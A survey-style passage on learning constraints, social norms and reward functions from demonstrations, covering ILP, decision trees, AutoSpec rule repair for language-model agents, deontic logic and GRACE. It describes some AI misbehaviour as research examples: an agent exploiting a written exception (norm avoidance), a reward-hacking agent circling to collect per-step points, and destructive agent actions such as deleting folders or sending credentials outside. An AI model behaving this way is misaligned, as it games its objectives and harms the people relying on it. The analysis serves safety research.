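| Individual bans | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Rules from ILP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods had the same number of rounds, and individual bans accumulate slowly, so a longer list of bans would probably have done better. The comparison does show how many more cases each guess covers when ILP generalises it. However, ILP took up most of the running time, and learning the rules took longer than the agents saved by having them.

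Baert and colleagues then built a larger road layout with both kinds of junction. The roads were in different places, so they had to redefine the predicates by hand, but they could keep the rules unchanged. Without rules, agents had a 22% chance of a violation during training and 2.4% afterwards. Agents with the rules from both junctions committed no violations during or after training. Agents with only the give-way rules had a 0.4% chance of a violation during training and committed none afterwards, although they hadn't been given the rule about red lights. They could learn that rule in training because they lost 10 points for every true violation, a penalty that a robot on a real street wouldn't have.

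*Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks about constraints instead of guessing them. For each candidate constraint, the program constructs a case that breaks it and asks whether the case is acceptable. If it is, the program drops the candidate. The answer to one such question would show whether the porter's outdoor route is forbidden, which even a thousand obedient runs to the laboratory could not. But a sudoku grid has 19,440 candidate constraints, far too many to ask a person about. Belmecheri and colleagues therefore train a neural network to answer the questions, and training it requires labelled examples, including unacceptable ones.

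### Conditions on measurements

The junction method has to go through every state and action, so it can't handle continuous measurements such as speed. In Baert, Leroux and Simoens' *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, a neural network first learns to reproduce the states that demonstrators visited. Its error is larger the more a state differs from the demonstrations. The program then trains an agent without the hidden rule. If this agent visits a state that the network reproduces badly, the program treats that state as a probable violation. A second network learns to separate these states from the demonstrated ones. Its three layers stand for comparisons, "and" and "or", so a person can read the trained network as a formula.

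They tried this on one simple task, in which an agent had to cross a square area with a forbidden region. The program learned that a position is forbidden if x is below 10.9 and y is above 7.6. The overlap between the learned region and the true one was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

Unlike the junction method, this one tolerates some violations in the record. When 10% of the demonstrators ignored the rule, the overlap was 0.81, and at 20% it was 0.67. At 30% it fell to 0.40, and the learned rule put the boundary at y = 13.8 instead of 7.6. That rule is as short and clear as the accurate one, so a reader couldn't tell from its form that it was wrong.

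In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) learn constraints without any examples of violations. A one-class decision tree splits the range of one measurement at a time to find the intervals where the demonstrations are concentrated. These intervals form boxes around what the demonstrators did, and everything outside the boxes is forbidden.

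In their illustration, demonstrators travel from the bottom left of a map to the top right and go round an obstacle. The tree encloses their paths in two boxes, a low one along the bottom and a tall one up the right-hand side. The forbidden area is then an "or" of six conditions, some of which are themselves joined by "and":

- x is below 0.1, or x is above 0.9
- or x is between 0.1 and 0.7, and y is either below 0.1 or above 0.3
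- or x is between 0.7 and 0.9, and y is either below 0.1 or above 0.9

This rule bans everything the demonstrators didn't do, apart from a small margin that the boxes allow. To shorten it, Baert and colleagues train an agent for the task under all the conditions and count how often it breaks each one. They delete the conditions it hardly ever breaks, because an agent seeking reward had no reason to break them anyway. In the example, one condition remains: x between 0.1 and 0.7 and y above 0.3. Shortening the rule therefore requires the nominal reward, which the tree didn't need.

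The remaining rules can still reflect the task more than the constraint. In a set of simulated tests, two kinds of robot had to avoid the same kinds of hazard, either while driving to a goal or while pushing a box to one. Baert and colleagues took rules learned in one setting and used them in another. These are the results for a simple robot driving to a goal:

| Where the rules came from | Reward | Cost from hazards |
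|---|---|---|
| The same robot and task | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| A car-like robot driving to a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| The same robot pushing a box | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When the robot drove, rules learned from the pushing task kept it away from hazards but also kept it from reaching its goal. When it pushed a box, rules learned from driving roughly doubled the penalties it incurred from hazards. Part of the problem was that the trained agents used as demonstrators were poor at pushing.

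The robots had sixteen distance sensors, and a reading of 1 meant that the robot was in a hazard. The true rule is therefore that no sensor may read 1. A clause with a variable for the sensor could state this in one line, but a tree has no variables, so it needs separate conditions for each sensor. The learned formula has more than a dozen parts, some with seven conditions, such as one that applies only when sensors 0, 7 and 14 are all within certain ranges. Each part is easy to evaluate, but it is hard to work out what the whole formula forbids.

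The tree did better on recordings of German motorway traffic. Agents with its rules left the road less often and had fewer collisions than agents with hand-designed penalties for both. The rules are also easier to interpret because the measurements have familiar meanings, which makes odd rules easier to spot. One forbids speeds below 20.67 metres per second, about 74 km/h, even in a traffic jam. Another pushes the car towards the left lane, and Baert and colleagues say it is debatable whether this is desirable.

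### Exceptions that arrive later

The learned rules described so far are all bans, and a ban that is too broad leaves the robot stuck. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) deals with this by turning each rule into a penalty. As in the junction method, an agent learns the task, the program picks out an action that the agent favours but no demonstrator took, and ILP generalises it. A neural network chooses the agent's actions, which is meant to let the method handle larger environments.

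In the *Symplex* case study, a simulated car first learns to stay on the road and to enter a junction only on green. New demonstrations then show drivers leaving the road to go round a pothole. If leaving the road were banned outright, the car could not get past. *Symplex* instead adds a rule about potholes and gives newer rules larger penalties than older ones. The car then incurs the smaller penalty for leaving the road, drives round the pothole and returns.

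This lets the program add an exception without starting again, but the exception isn't in the text of the rule. Someone who reads "leaving the road is invalid" has to look up the penalties to find out when the car will leave it anyway. The car may also leave the road for other reasons, such as a shortcut whose benefit outweighs the penalty. The ranking also depends on what the car learns first. If it had learned about potholes first, staying on the road would have had the larger penalty.

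A person can help the ILP program that Deane and Ray use find a clearer rule by rejecting a proposed clause and suggesting a predicate to consider, such as "just before a pothole". The program can then search for a version of the road rule that includes the exception. Deane and Ray illustrate this with a single traffic simulation and give no accuracy figures.

### Repairing rules for language-model agents

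Often, rules already exist but work badly. This is common with agents built on language models, which can delete files or send data over a network. A designer's rules for blocking dangerous actions may also block harmless ones, or fail to cover a new tool. Users produce labelled examples when they approve or reject individual actions. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that uses these labels to repair the existing rules.

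AutoSpec works with traces, which are records of everything an agent did in a session. A person labels each whole trace safe or unsafe. A rule consists of a trigger, which specifies the kind of event to inspect, and a list of predicates that must all hold for that event. If any rule matches any event, AutoSpec classifies the whole trace as unsafe.

In each round, the program runs the current rules on all the labelled traces and collects the mistakes, called counterexamples. These are either false alarms, where a rule is too broad and flags a safe trace, or misses, where the rules are too narrow and none of them flags an unsafe trace.

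Next, the program uses ILP to find out which predicates would help. The misses are the positive examples and the false alarms are the negative ones. Since a label doesn't identify the step at fault, the program records which predicates held at each step. It then looks for the smallest combination that occurs in every miss and in no false alarm. This combination doesn't go straight into the rules. It only suggests which of the 16 to 24 available predicates to try in the next stage, where AutoSpec can make four kinds of edit:

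| Edit | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | Block deletions → block deletions of system files | Fewer false alarms |
| Add an exception | Block deletions → block deletions except of temporary files | Fewer false alarms |
| Add a rule | Also block a command that deletes whole folders | Fewer misses |
| Remove a condition | Block deletions of system files → block deletions | Fewer misses |

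The program generates many edited versions of the rules and tests each on all the labelled traces, not just on the mistakes. It ranks the versions by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses. It breaks ties first by precision, the share of flagged traces that are unsafe, then by the number of unresolved mistakes, and finally by the number of rules. It accepts the best version only if it beats the current rules, and otherwise stops. It also stops when it reaches a target score or a maximum number of rounds.

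Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a rule about deleting files. The first version blocks every destructive command:

```
destructive_os_inst
```

This causes false alarms when an agent deletes temporary files, so the program adds an exception:

```
destructive_os_inst and not is_temp_file
```

The rule still misses unsafe deletions by shutil.rmtree, a Python function that removes a folder and everything in it. The program therefore adds a second rule:

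```
(destructive_os_inst and not is_temp_file) or uses_shutil_rmtree
```

Because the rules are readable, a person can see a remaining flaw and correct it straight away. The exception for temporary files applies only to the first part, so the rules now block an agent that uses shutil.rmtree to clear a temporary folder. AutoSpec would detect this only if the labelled traces included such a case.

Rules about single events also have trouble with sequences. Reading a password and contacting an outside server are each often harmless, but doing one after the other may be theft. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, ILP suggests combining "reads credentials" with "contacts an external host", although the two happen at different steps. By their definition, a rule matches only if all its predicates hold for the same event, so this rule would work only if one of its predicates also tracked earlier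 steps.

### How accurate the repaired rules are

Ma and colleagues used 191 traces of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. Of the code traces, 91 were unsafe and came from an existing benchmark. The researchers generated the other 100, which were safe, by asking a language model for harmless operations that resembled the unsafe ones but "avoid triggering security predicates". This probably made the safe and unsafe code traces easier to separate with predicates than they would be in real use. Of the household traces, 52 were unsafe, for example because a robot carried liquid near electronics.

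| | Code: F1 | False alarms | Misses | Household: F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' original rules | 0.70 | 31 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.81 | 0 | 12 | 0.88 | 9 | 4 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 0.48 | 0 | 26 | 0.67 | 0 | 26 |
| AutoSpec | 0.98 | 2 | 0 | 0.93 | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules were too broad for code and too narrow for household tasks, and AutoSpec improved them in both domains. The classifier was a language model that saw five labelled examples of each kind and judged each trace directly. It performed nearly as well as AutoSpec on household tasks, but ten practitioners found its decisions harder to understand and correct than AutoSpec's rules.

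Ma and colleagues describe these as scores on traces that AutoSpec had not learned from, but the counts don't fit that description. A recall of 0.942 with three misses means that AutoSpec caught 49 of 52 unsafe household traces. The household dataset has only 52 unsafe traces, so the test can't have left any out for AutoSpec to learn from separately. Both of AutoSpec's scores also match its scores on its training traces to three decimal places. On code, the counts imply 48 unsafe traces for AutoSpec but 38 for the other methods, so the methods may not have been tested on the same traces.

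Ma and colleagues got better evidence about new tasks from a separate test, in which AutoSpec learned rules from a random 70% of the traces and they tested the rules on the other 30%. F1 was 0.973 on the training traces and 0.957 on the test traces for code, and 0.889 and 0.842 for household tasks. The rules held up well on unseen traces, but the household test had only about 30 traces, so one more error would lower its F1 by at least 0.02. The new tasks also came from the same sources as the old ones, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would work for a new tool or a hazard that no predicate describes.

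Ma and colleagues also measured how much ILP contributes by replacing it with a simpler method that ranks predicates by how many traces each one covers. On the code traces, F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.20. That test started from a rule that never matched anything and was scored on the same traces the program had learned from. In a similar test on household traces, which started from the experts' rules, F1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.76. ILP improved the result in every comparison, but the fall to 0.20 was the largest.

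Allowing several edits at once also raised F1 on the code traces, which was 0.72 when the program could make only one edit at a time. A new rule that catches a missed trace may also cause false alarms, and if these lower the score, the program rejects the rule. If the program can add the rule together with an exception that prevents the false alarms, it can accept both.

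## When a regularity counts as a social norm

A program can predict the porter perfectly without establishing that the porter is following a rule. The ten trips through the lobby on red have at least four possible explanations:

| Why the porter avoids the corridor on red | What happens if a colleague uses it |
|---|---|
| The hospital forbids it (a norm) | Someone may object |
| The doors lock (a physical limit) | The colleague can't get in |
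| The porter always turns that way on red (a habit) | Nobody minds |
| The porter dislikes the noise there on red (a private preference) | Nobody minds |

Scobee and Sastry's method would return the same ban in all four cases, but only the norm gives the delivery robot a reason to stay out. Locked doors would keep the robot out anyway, and it has no reason to copy the porter's habits or tastes.

### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

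Deontic logic sorts norms into obligations, permissions and prohibitions (Alcaraz, 2026, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*). Any one of these is enough to define the other two. For example, an act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if it isn't forbidden.

By this definition everything obligatory is also permitted, although "you may" usually means that you don't have to. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) therefore uses three categories that don't overlap: obligatory, optional and impermissible. If a law-abiding porter goes through the lobby, that route is either obligatory or optional, but we can't tell which. If a second porter goes outdoors on red and nobody complains, going through the lobby is probably optional.

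These categories don't separate norms from habits, but a definition by Sarathy (2020), quoted by Olson and Forbus, does. An instruction to do or not do something in a certain context is a norm if enough people in the community follow it and also demand that others follow it. Habits and tastes aren't norms because nobody demands that colleagues share them. Staying out of a locked corridor isn't a norm either, because the lock makes such a demand unnecessary.

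Reactions are therefore better evidence of a norm than behaviour alone, though silence is hard to interpret. Olson and Forbus imagine a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor while the adults say nothing. The child can't tell whether throwing shells is obligatory or optional, and can rule out a prohibition only by assuming that the adults noticed and were willing to speak up.

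### Three hard cases

Suppose every porter agrees that staff must clean their hands before entering the ward, but none of them does. By Sarathy's definition this isn't a norm, because nobody follows it. Olson and Forbus disagree, pointing out that most people consider cheating impermissible even though it is common. They therefore record how often people do something separately from how people judge it. Their approach seems better, because a community can hold its members to a rule that they keep breaking. But a program that only observed what the porters did would classify hand-cleaning as optional. If the porters also stopped demanding it, the rule might remain in the staff handbook, but it would no longer be a social norm.

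Suppose porters stay out of the corridor only because they would otherwise lose a day's pay. This is still a norm if they demand it of one another, since the definition doesn't depend on why people comply. If they stay out because a thief threatens anyone who enters, there is no norm, because no member of the community demands it of another. Recordings of porters turning back would look the same in both cases.

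The third case is a custom of one group. Night porters let nurses use the lift first, but day porters don't. This is a norm among the night porters, and a robot on the night shift should follow it. A program that pools recordings from both shifts would find only a weak tendency, while one given only night-shift recordings may apply the custom to the whole hospital. To learn the rule correctly, a program needs recordings from both shifts and a predicate for the shift.

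### How observed compliance becomes a shared norm

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulate a small community whose members infer its norms by watching one another. The agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty, and cleaning the river takes effort but earns no points directly. Each agent has a visible role, such as cleaner or farmer, so a norm can apply to only one group.

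The agents choose from 68 candidate rules. The 31 prohibitions include "don't take apples from someone else's land". Most of the 37 obligations have a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The list also contains pointless rules, such as "don't move while facing east". A learner starts by giving each rule a 5% probability of being in force, so it expects about three to be.

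Each time another agent acts, the learner updates these probabilities in three steps:

1. For each candidate rule, work out how good each action would be if that were the only rule in force. Breaking a prohibition costs 1 point. Once something triggers an obligation, the agent plans to fulfil it instead of collecting apples.
2. Turn these values into probabilities with the exponential formula from the maximum-entropy assumption, applied to single actions instead of whole trajectories.
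3. Raise the probability of the rule if it made the observed action more likely, and lower it otherwise.

For a rule ν and an observed action a, the third step is Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\nu \mid a)}{P(\text{not } \nu \mid a)} = \frac{P(a \mid \nu)}{P(a \mid \text{not } \nu)} \times \frac{P(\nu)}{P(\text{not } \nu)}$$

Suppose an agent can choose between two equally good moves, and the candidate rule forbids one of them. The agent picks the allowed move half the time if there is no rule, and 73% of the time if there is a rule with a 1-point penalty for breaking it. Each compliant choice multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.46. The odds start at 1 to 19, so 16 compliant choices in a row bring the probability to 95%, the level at which the learner starts to obey. A violation multiplies the odds by 0.54, which takes about two more compliant choices to offset.

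Compliance is stronger evidence of a norm when it means giving up a reward. If the forbidden move would have earned an extra point, each compliant choice multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.86. But the method assumes that the learner knows what the others want. If the learner didn't know that all the agents disliked a certain kind of apple, it would mistake their shared taste for a norm.

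In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. The table shows averages over 13 runs:

| Steps observed | Share of the five norms learned | Share of learned rules that were among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that trial-and-error methods need millions of steps. However, the newcomer's list became less accurate as it grew. Some of the extra rules follow from the real ones. For example, a cleaner who must clean when the river is 30% dirty must also clean when it is 40% dirty. The program updates each rule separately, so it can't discard the second when the first already explains the behaviour. Counting these rules as errors makes the result look worse than it is. Other rules were false. Newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is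 more than 55% dirty, but regular cleaning had kept it from getting that dirty.

The newcomer also failed to learn that farmers must pay cleaners, giving this norm an average probability of only 40%. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to hand over the apples, and the program probably counted the farmers' failures to pay as evidence against the norm.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms survive when their followers leave, by replacing six agents one by one with newcomers who knew no norms. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent stayed for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with stays of 600 steps. A newcomer had only one other agent in the same role to learn from. Every ten steps, agents also redrew the set of rules they followed, and they often dropped an obligation before fulfilling it.

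In the last experiment, three agents started with no norms. Each picked rules at random, in proportion to the probabilities it currently gave them, followed them for 15 steps and picked again. When one agent happened to follow a rule, the others raised that rule's probability and so became more likely to follow it. The group converged on shared rules this way, but many were pointless, including the one about facing east.

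By Sarathy's definition, these are shared habits rather than norms, because the agents could not demand anything from one another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it.

### Asking people instead of watching them

A robot can also ask which actions are permissible. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on a university campus. At each place, it could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions, such as talking loudly or walking around, were permissible. An experimenter typed the answers.

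For each action and kind of place, the robot stored an interval between 0 (not permitted) and 1 (permitted). A first answer of "no" gave [0, 0] and a first "yes" gave [1, 1]. When the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second, the interval became [0, 0.5]. A person can therefore see where the answers conflicted.

Intervals with no width, such as [1, 1], are less certain than they look because each rests on a single answer. The robot could ask at most 30 questions, and it recorded 24 intervals. Six of these reflect conflicting answers, so each of the six took at least two questions. The robot must therefore have asked exactly 30 questions, two for each of those six intervals and one for each of the other 18. Every time it asked the same question in a second place of the same kind, it got a different answer.

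Olson and Forbus's program learns from sentences, using their wording to distinguish what people should do ("You should not steal") from what they do ("People sometimes steal"). It stores both under the same behaviour. For each sentence, it assigns a weight of 0.9 to one answer and leaves 0.1 unassigned, because no speaker is completely reliable.

In their example, five sources give advice about eating on a bus. Two say it is allowed, two say not to, and one says you should. The resulting intervals are about 0.47 to 0.48 for both optional and impermissible, and about 0.04 for obligatory. The intervals are narrow because there is plenty of evidence, even though that evidence is split. The program gives a stranger's advice the same weight as the bus driver's, although the driver presumably has more authority.

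The program recognised all 100 sentences that stated a norm or a common practice, but misclassified 4 of the 135 other sentences as stating one. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. Olson and Forbus wrote or simplified the sentences to fit the patterns the program could recognise, so these results don't show how well it would handle ordinary conversation.

### Breaking a rule for a good reason

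People sometimes break norms they accept. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* gives the example of exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. Its method learns penalties, so an agent breaks a rule when the benefit exceeds the penalty. In its test grids, the penalty was 50 points for breaking a constraint and 4 for each straight move, so crossing a forbidden cell was worthwhile only if it saved at least 13 straight moves.

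Unlike the limits on averages that Gaurav and colleagues learn, a penalty can explain why the porter used the corridor on red for the bleeding patient. With a penalty of 10 points, the corridor scores −14 on a routine run and the lobby −6, so the porter takes the lobby. If delay matters ten times as much in an emergency, the corridor scores −50 and the lobby −60, so the porter takes the corridor.

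The penalty works here only if the learner has an accurate measure of how much more delay matters in an emergency. A robot with this penalty might also use the corridor on red for a routine delivery that was running late. The logic program with "not emergency" in its clause would not allow that.

Written exceptions have a weakness that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms instead of openly breaking them. For example, a robot that may use the corridor only in an emergency might learn to carry an emergency sample on every trip.

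### When two norms conflict

Two norms conflict when both are obligatory but nobody can satisfy both. In standard deontic logic, a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory, which makes the set of norms useless as a guide. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid this by letting a robot temporarily suspend norms, with a penalty for doing so.

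Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic with a weight. At every step, the robot can keep a norm or suspend it and incur its weight as a penalty. While a norm is suspended, the automaton that tracks its formula stays in the same state, as if that step hadn't happened. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty, counting each step 1% less than the one before.

They tested this on a simulated cleaning robot with four norms:

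| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't let people get injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person in the next room has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. The robot vacuums up the glass because the resulting damage to itself carries a penalty of 200, while leaving the glass for a single step carries a penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001.

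In another scenario, the person is on the phone and the robot can give a warning. The expected penalty for interrupting is about 4, and the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 104 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

Anyone can check this reasoning and see which norm the robot gave up and why. But the second decision depends heavily on how quickly the penalties for future violations shrink. If each step counted only 0.4% less than the one before, leaving the room dirty forever would carry a total penalty of 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that counting future violations for less at all is debatable.

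They set the weights by hand. Their later paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, presents an algorithm that infers the weights from observed behaviour when the norms are already known. The planning method's running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, so the method suits only small sets of norms.

### A pedestrian on a green light

People can also write down a norm that the examples don't cover. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) uses a simulation to show what one written rule can add to demonstrations. In the simulation, a car may enter a pedestrian crossing only if the light is green, no pedestrian is within 3 metres and there is no emergency vehicle. The car must not stop on the crossing.

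The programs had to learn this from 300 simulated drivers who always obeyed. Pedestrians in these demonstrations crossed only when the cars had a red light, so no driver met a nearby pedestrian on green. About 81 of the 216 situations in which a car could move never occurred.

Sulc's method learns a number between 0 and 1 for how permitted each move is, and flags a move as a violation if the number is below 0.5. It treats something as obligatory if it is true after every permitted move. The written rule was "never be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it". Sulc tested this rule as a filter on the output of a trained classifier, and also as part of training, together with the principle that at least one move is always permitted. The table also includes a lookup that permits only moves that appear in the demonstrations.

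| | Entering with a pedestrian on the crossing: flagged | Entering with a pedestrian 1–2 m away: flagged | Waiting for a pedestrian on green: wrongly flagged | Law-abiding drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Classifier, demonstrations only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Classifier with the rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Rule and principle used in training | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

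The classifier trained only on demonstrations never flagged a car that had a green light and drove at a pedestrian. The demonstrations included many cars entering on green and none holding back. The lookup flagged these cars only because it flagged everything new.

Adding the rule as a filter fixed only the case it describes. Training with the rule also had some effect on nearby cases, such as a pedestrian 1 metre from the crossing. However, the 29% varied widely between runs (standard deviation 21 percentage points), so a designer who cares about pedestrians near the crossing should write a rule for them too.

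Wrongly flagged waits fell because of the principle that some move is always permitted. With the filter but without this principle, a car facing a pedestrian on green was permitted neither to enter nor to wait. When no move is permitted, every statement is vacuously true of all permitted moves, so everything becomes obligatory, as happens when norms conflict. The principle let the program infer that the car may wait, even though no driver had done so. The program still failed to learn that a car may wait on green when the pedestrian is further away, because no driver did this and neither the rule nor the principle implies it.

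### Common behaviour and right behaviour

Even a perfectly learned norm may be a bad one. Olson and Forbus trace the distinction between what people do and what they ought to do back to Hume. If a hospital's staff routinely made patients from one neighbourhood wait longest, a program could learn that rule accurately, and more recordings would only add evidence for it. Asking the staff might not reveal the problem, since they might approve of the practice. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson defines morality as a set of objective norms that may be absent from the minds and behaviour of any given population. Under this definition, some moral norms may have no examples to learn from.

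One reply is that people can at least argue about a rule they can read. Scheutz and Little object that agents trained by reinforcement learning never form principles they could reason with, trade off or cite to justify a violation. If the hospital's rule is written out as "patients from this neighbourhood go last", a patient can object to it and a manager can delete it, whereas a patient who suspects that the rule is hidden in a network's weights first has to prove that it exists. The reply is convincing only if patients can see the rule and someone with the power to change it has to answer them.

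## Reward functions written as code

Formulas and logic programs can only combine the predicates a designer has supplied. Ordinary code can also count events, remember what happened earlier and define new tests. Program synthesis automatically constructs a program that meets some requirement, such as giving the right output for each of a set of inputs. Program synthesis from demonstrations starts from recorded behaviour instead, and Zhou and Li (2021) point out in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* that demonstrations aren't inputs and outputs of the program the learner is looking for. Nobody wrote down a reward for each of the porter's steps, so the learner needs a reward function under which the porter's choices make sense.

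### Three tasks that produce code

It is easy to confuse this with two other tasks that also end in a piece of code:

| Task | What the learner starts from | What it might return for the porter |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward from behaviour | The twelve recorded runs | "Entering the corridor on red costs 100 points" |
| Write a reward from a description | "Deliver quickly, but stay out of the corridor on red" | The same function |
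| Write the policy itself | Either of these | "If the light is red, turn towards the lobby" |

*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) separates programs that choose a robot's actions from programs that compute rewards. The difference matters when the robot's surroundings change. If the lobby closes, a robot with the policy in the table is stuck, but one with the reward function can work out that it should go outdoors.

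Writing a reward function from a description requires someone to already know the rule. In *Don't Do That!* (2025), for example, a user states a prohibition such as "Avoid the fireplace's heat dissipation zone", and a language model turns it into a yes-or-no test in Python.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model, GPT-4, to write whole reward functions. The model receives a description of the task and the simulation's source code, and writes 16 candidate functions. Eureka trains a robot with each candidate and measures how well the robot performs the task. It then returns the best candidate to the model with a summary of the training, and the model writes 16 more. After five rounds, the rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks.

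But Eureka picks the best candidate using the true measure of success, which someone has to supply. If the hospital's measure counts only prompt deliveries, Eureka will pick a reward that sends the robot down the corridor on red.

### A sketch with gaps

Zhou and Li divide the work of inferring a reward between a person and a program. The person writes a sketch, which is a reward function with some numbers missing. In one of their tasks, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Simplified, the sketch looks like this:

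```
reach the goal   -> ?1
unlock the door  -> ?2
close the door   -> ?3
pick up the key  -> ?4
drop the key     -> ?5, or 0 if the door has been unlocked
```

The last line depends on the past, which a reward based only on the current position could not do. Some ways of filling the gaps would fail badly. If picking up the key earns 5 points and dropping it loses 3, the agent gains 2 points each time it does both and has no need to open the door. The person therefore adds constraints on the gaps, such as ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0.

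The program then uses demonstrations to choose the numbers. A neural network learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those the current numbers would favour, and the program adjusts the numbers to make the two harder to tell apart. It penalises numbers that break the constraints but doesn't rule them out, so someone should check the final values.

Ten demonstrations were enough in each of three kinds of maze. One demonstration worked just as well in two of them, but in the hardest, performance fell sharply with fewer than six. The sketches reward events such as unlocking a door and aren't tied to one map, so Zhou and Li could reuse the rewards in larger mazes. Agents there learned faster with these rewards than with the environment's own reward, which is given only for finishing.

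However, much of the knowledge came from the person who wrote the sketch. In the larger DoorKey maze, even random numbers that satisfied the constraints trained agents faster than the environment's reward did, although the learned numbers were better still. In a harder maze, random numbers were worse than the environment's reward, so the demonstrations mattered more. A sketch for the porter would have to list "enter the corridor on red" as an event. The demonstrations could then help set the penalty, but the program couldn't add the event if the sketch's writer had never thought about the light.

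Loopholes also appear when a language model writes the whole function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a model to write rewards from descriptions of similar mazes. One of its functions for DoorKey gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps earned 1 point, the most the environment gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. In a maze where the agent had to avoid lava, success averaged 38.2% with the model's rewards and 64.4% with the environment's own, although results varied widely between runs. The reward for each step is easy to see in the code, but a reader still has to work out how an agent could exploit it.

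### Goals that people invent

Learning rewards as code only makes sense if code can express what people want. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom. The researchers collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a small programming language they had designed for the purpose. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The program for this game contains the goal and both prohibitions, and checks them as the player acts.

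Davidson and colleagues then counted the structures in these programs, ignoring the specific objects involved. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all uses, but 63 of the 126 structures appeared only once. The rug-and-desk game used two of those 63. A library of common building blocks would therefore cover much of what people ask for, but could easily miss an unusual condition.

This is good evidence that programs can represent such goals, though the translations may have lost some details. But the players described their games in words, so it isn't evidence that a learner could recover the goals by watching. A recording of someone throwing a block from the rug fits the game both with and without the rule about the rug.

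### How GRACE writes rewards from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, try to infer the whole reward function, without a human sketch. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model looks at some of the demonstrations and writes a set of Python functions. Each takes a state and returns a number.
2. An evolutionary search improves the functions. It picks one, favouring those that work well, and gives the model its code along with examples of states it scored badly. The model writes a corrected version. The search keeps the 20 best functions and repeats this for up to 100 rounds.
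3. An agent trains with the best function. Its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search can start again.

The second stage resembles AutoSpec's repair of rules from its mistakes, except that the language model can rewrite the function in any way it likes. To compare functions, the search uses

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_e}\big[\log D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_n}\big[\log(1 - D_r(s))\big], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

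S_e is the set of expert states, S_n is the set of negative states, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action a in state s. D is the estimated probability that the state came from an expert. If π is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives a D of 94% and a reward of −2 gives 21%. A function therefore scores well if it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to negative states.

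One series of functions rewarded an agent for following instructions such as "go to the red ball". An early version gave the full 100 points when the agent was next to the ball or when the ball had disappeared from the grid. A later version gave them only when the ball was directly in front of the agent, and added a small reward for getting closer. For this version, the language model wrote a new test that determines which way the agent is facing.

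In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) also generate such tests automatically. Their program writes code that detects events such as "ball rolls over obstacle" in raw simulation records. They use the resulting vocabulary of events to turn plain-language goals into reward programs.

Sapora and colleagues emphasise that GRACE needs no description of the task, but some demonstrations came with an instruction, such as "set a timer 6 hours from now", and the learned functions read it. In those cases GRACE had less to infer than it would have from behaviour alone.

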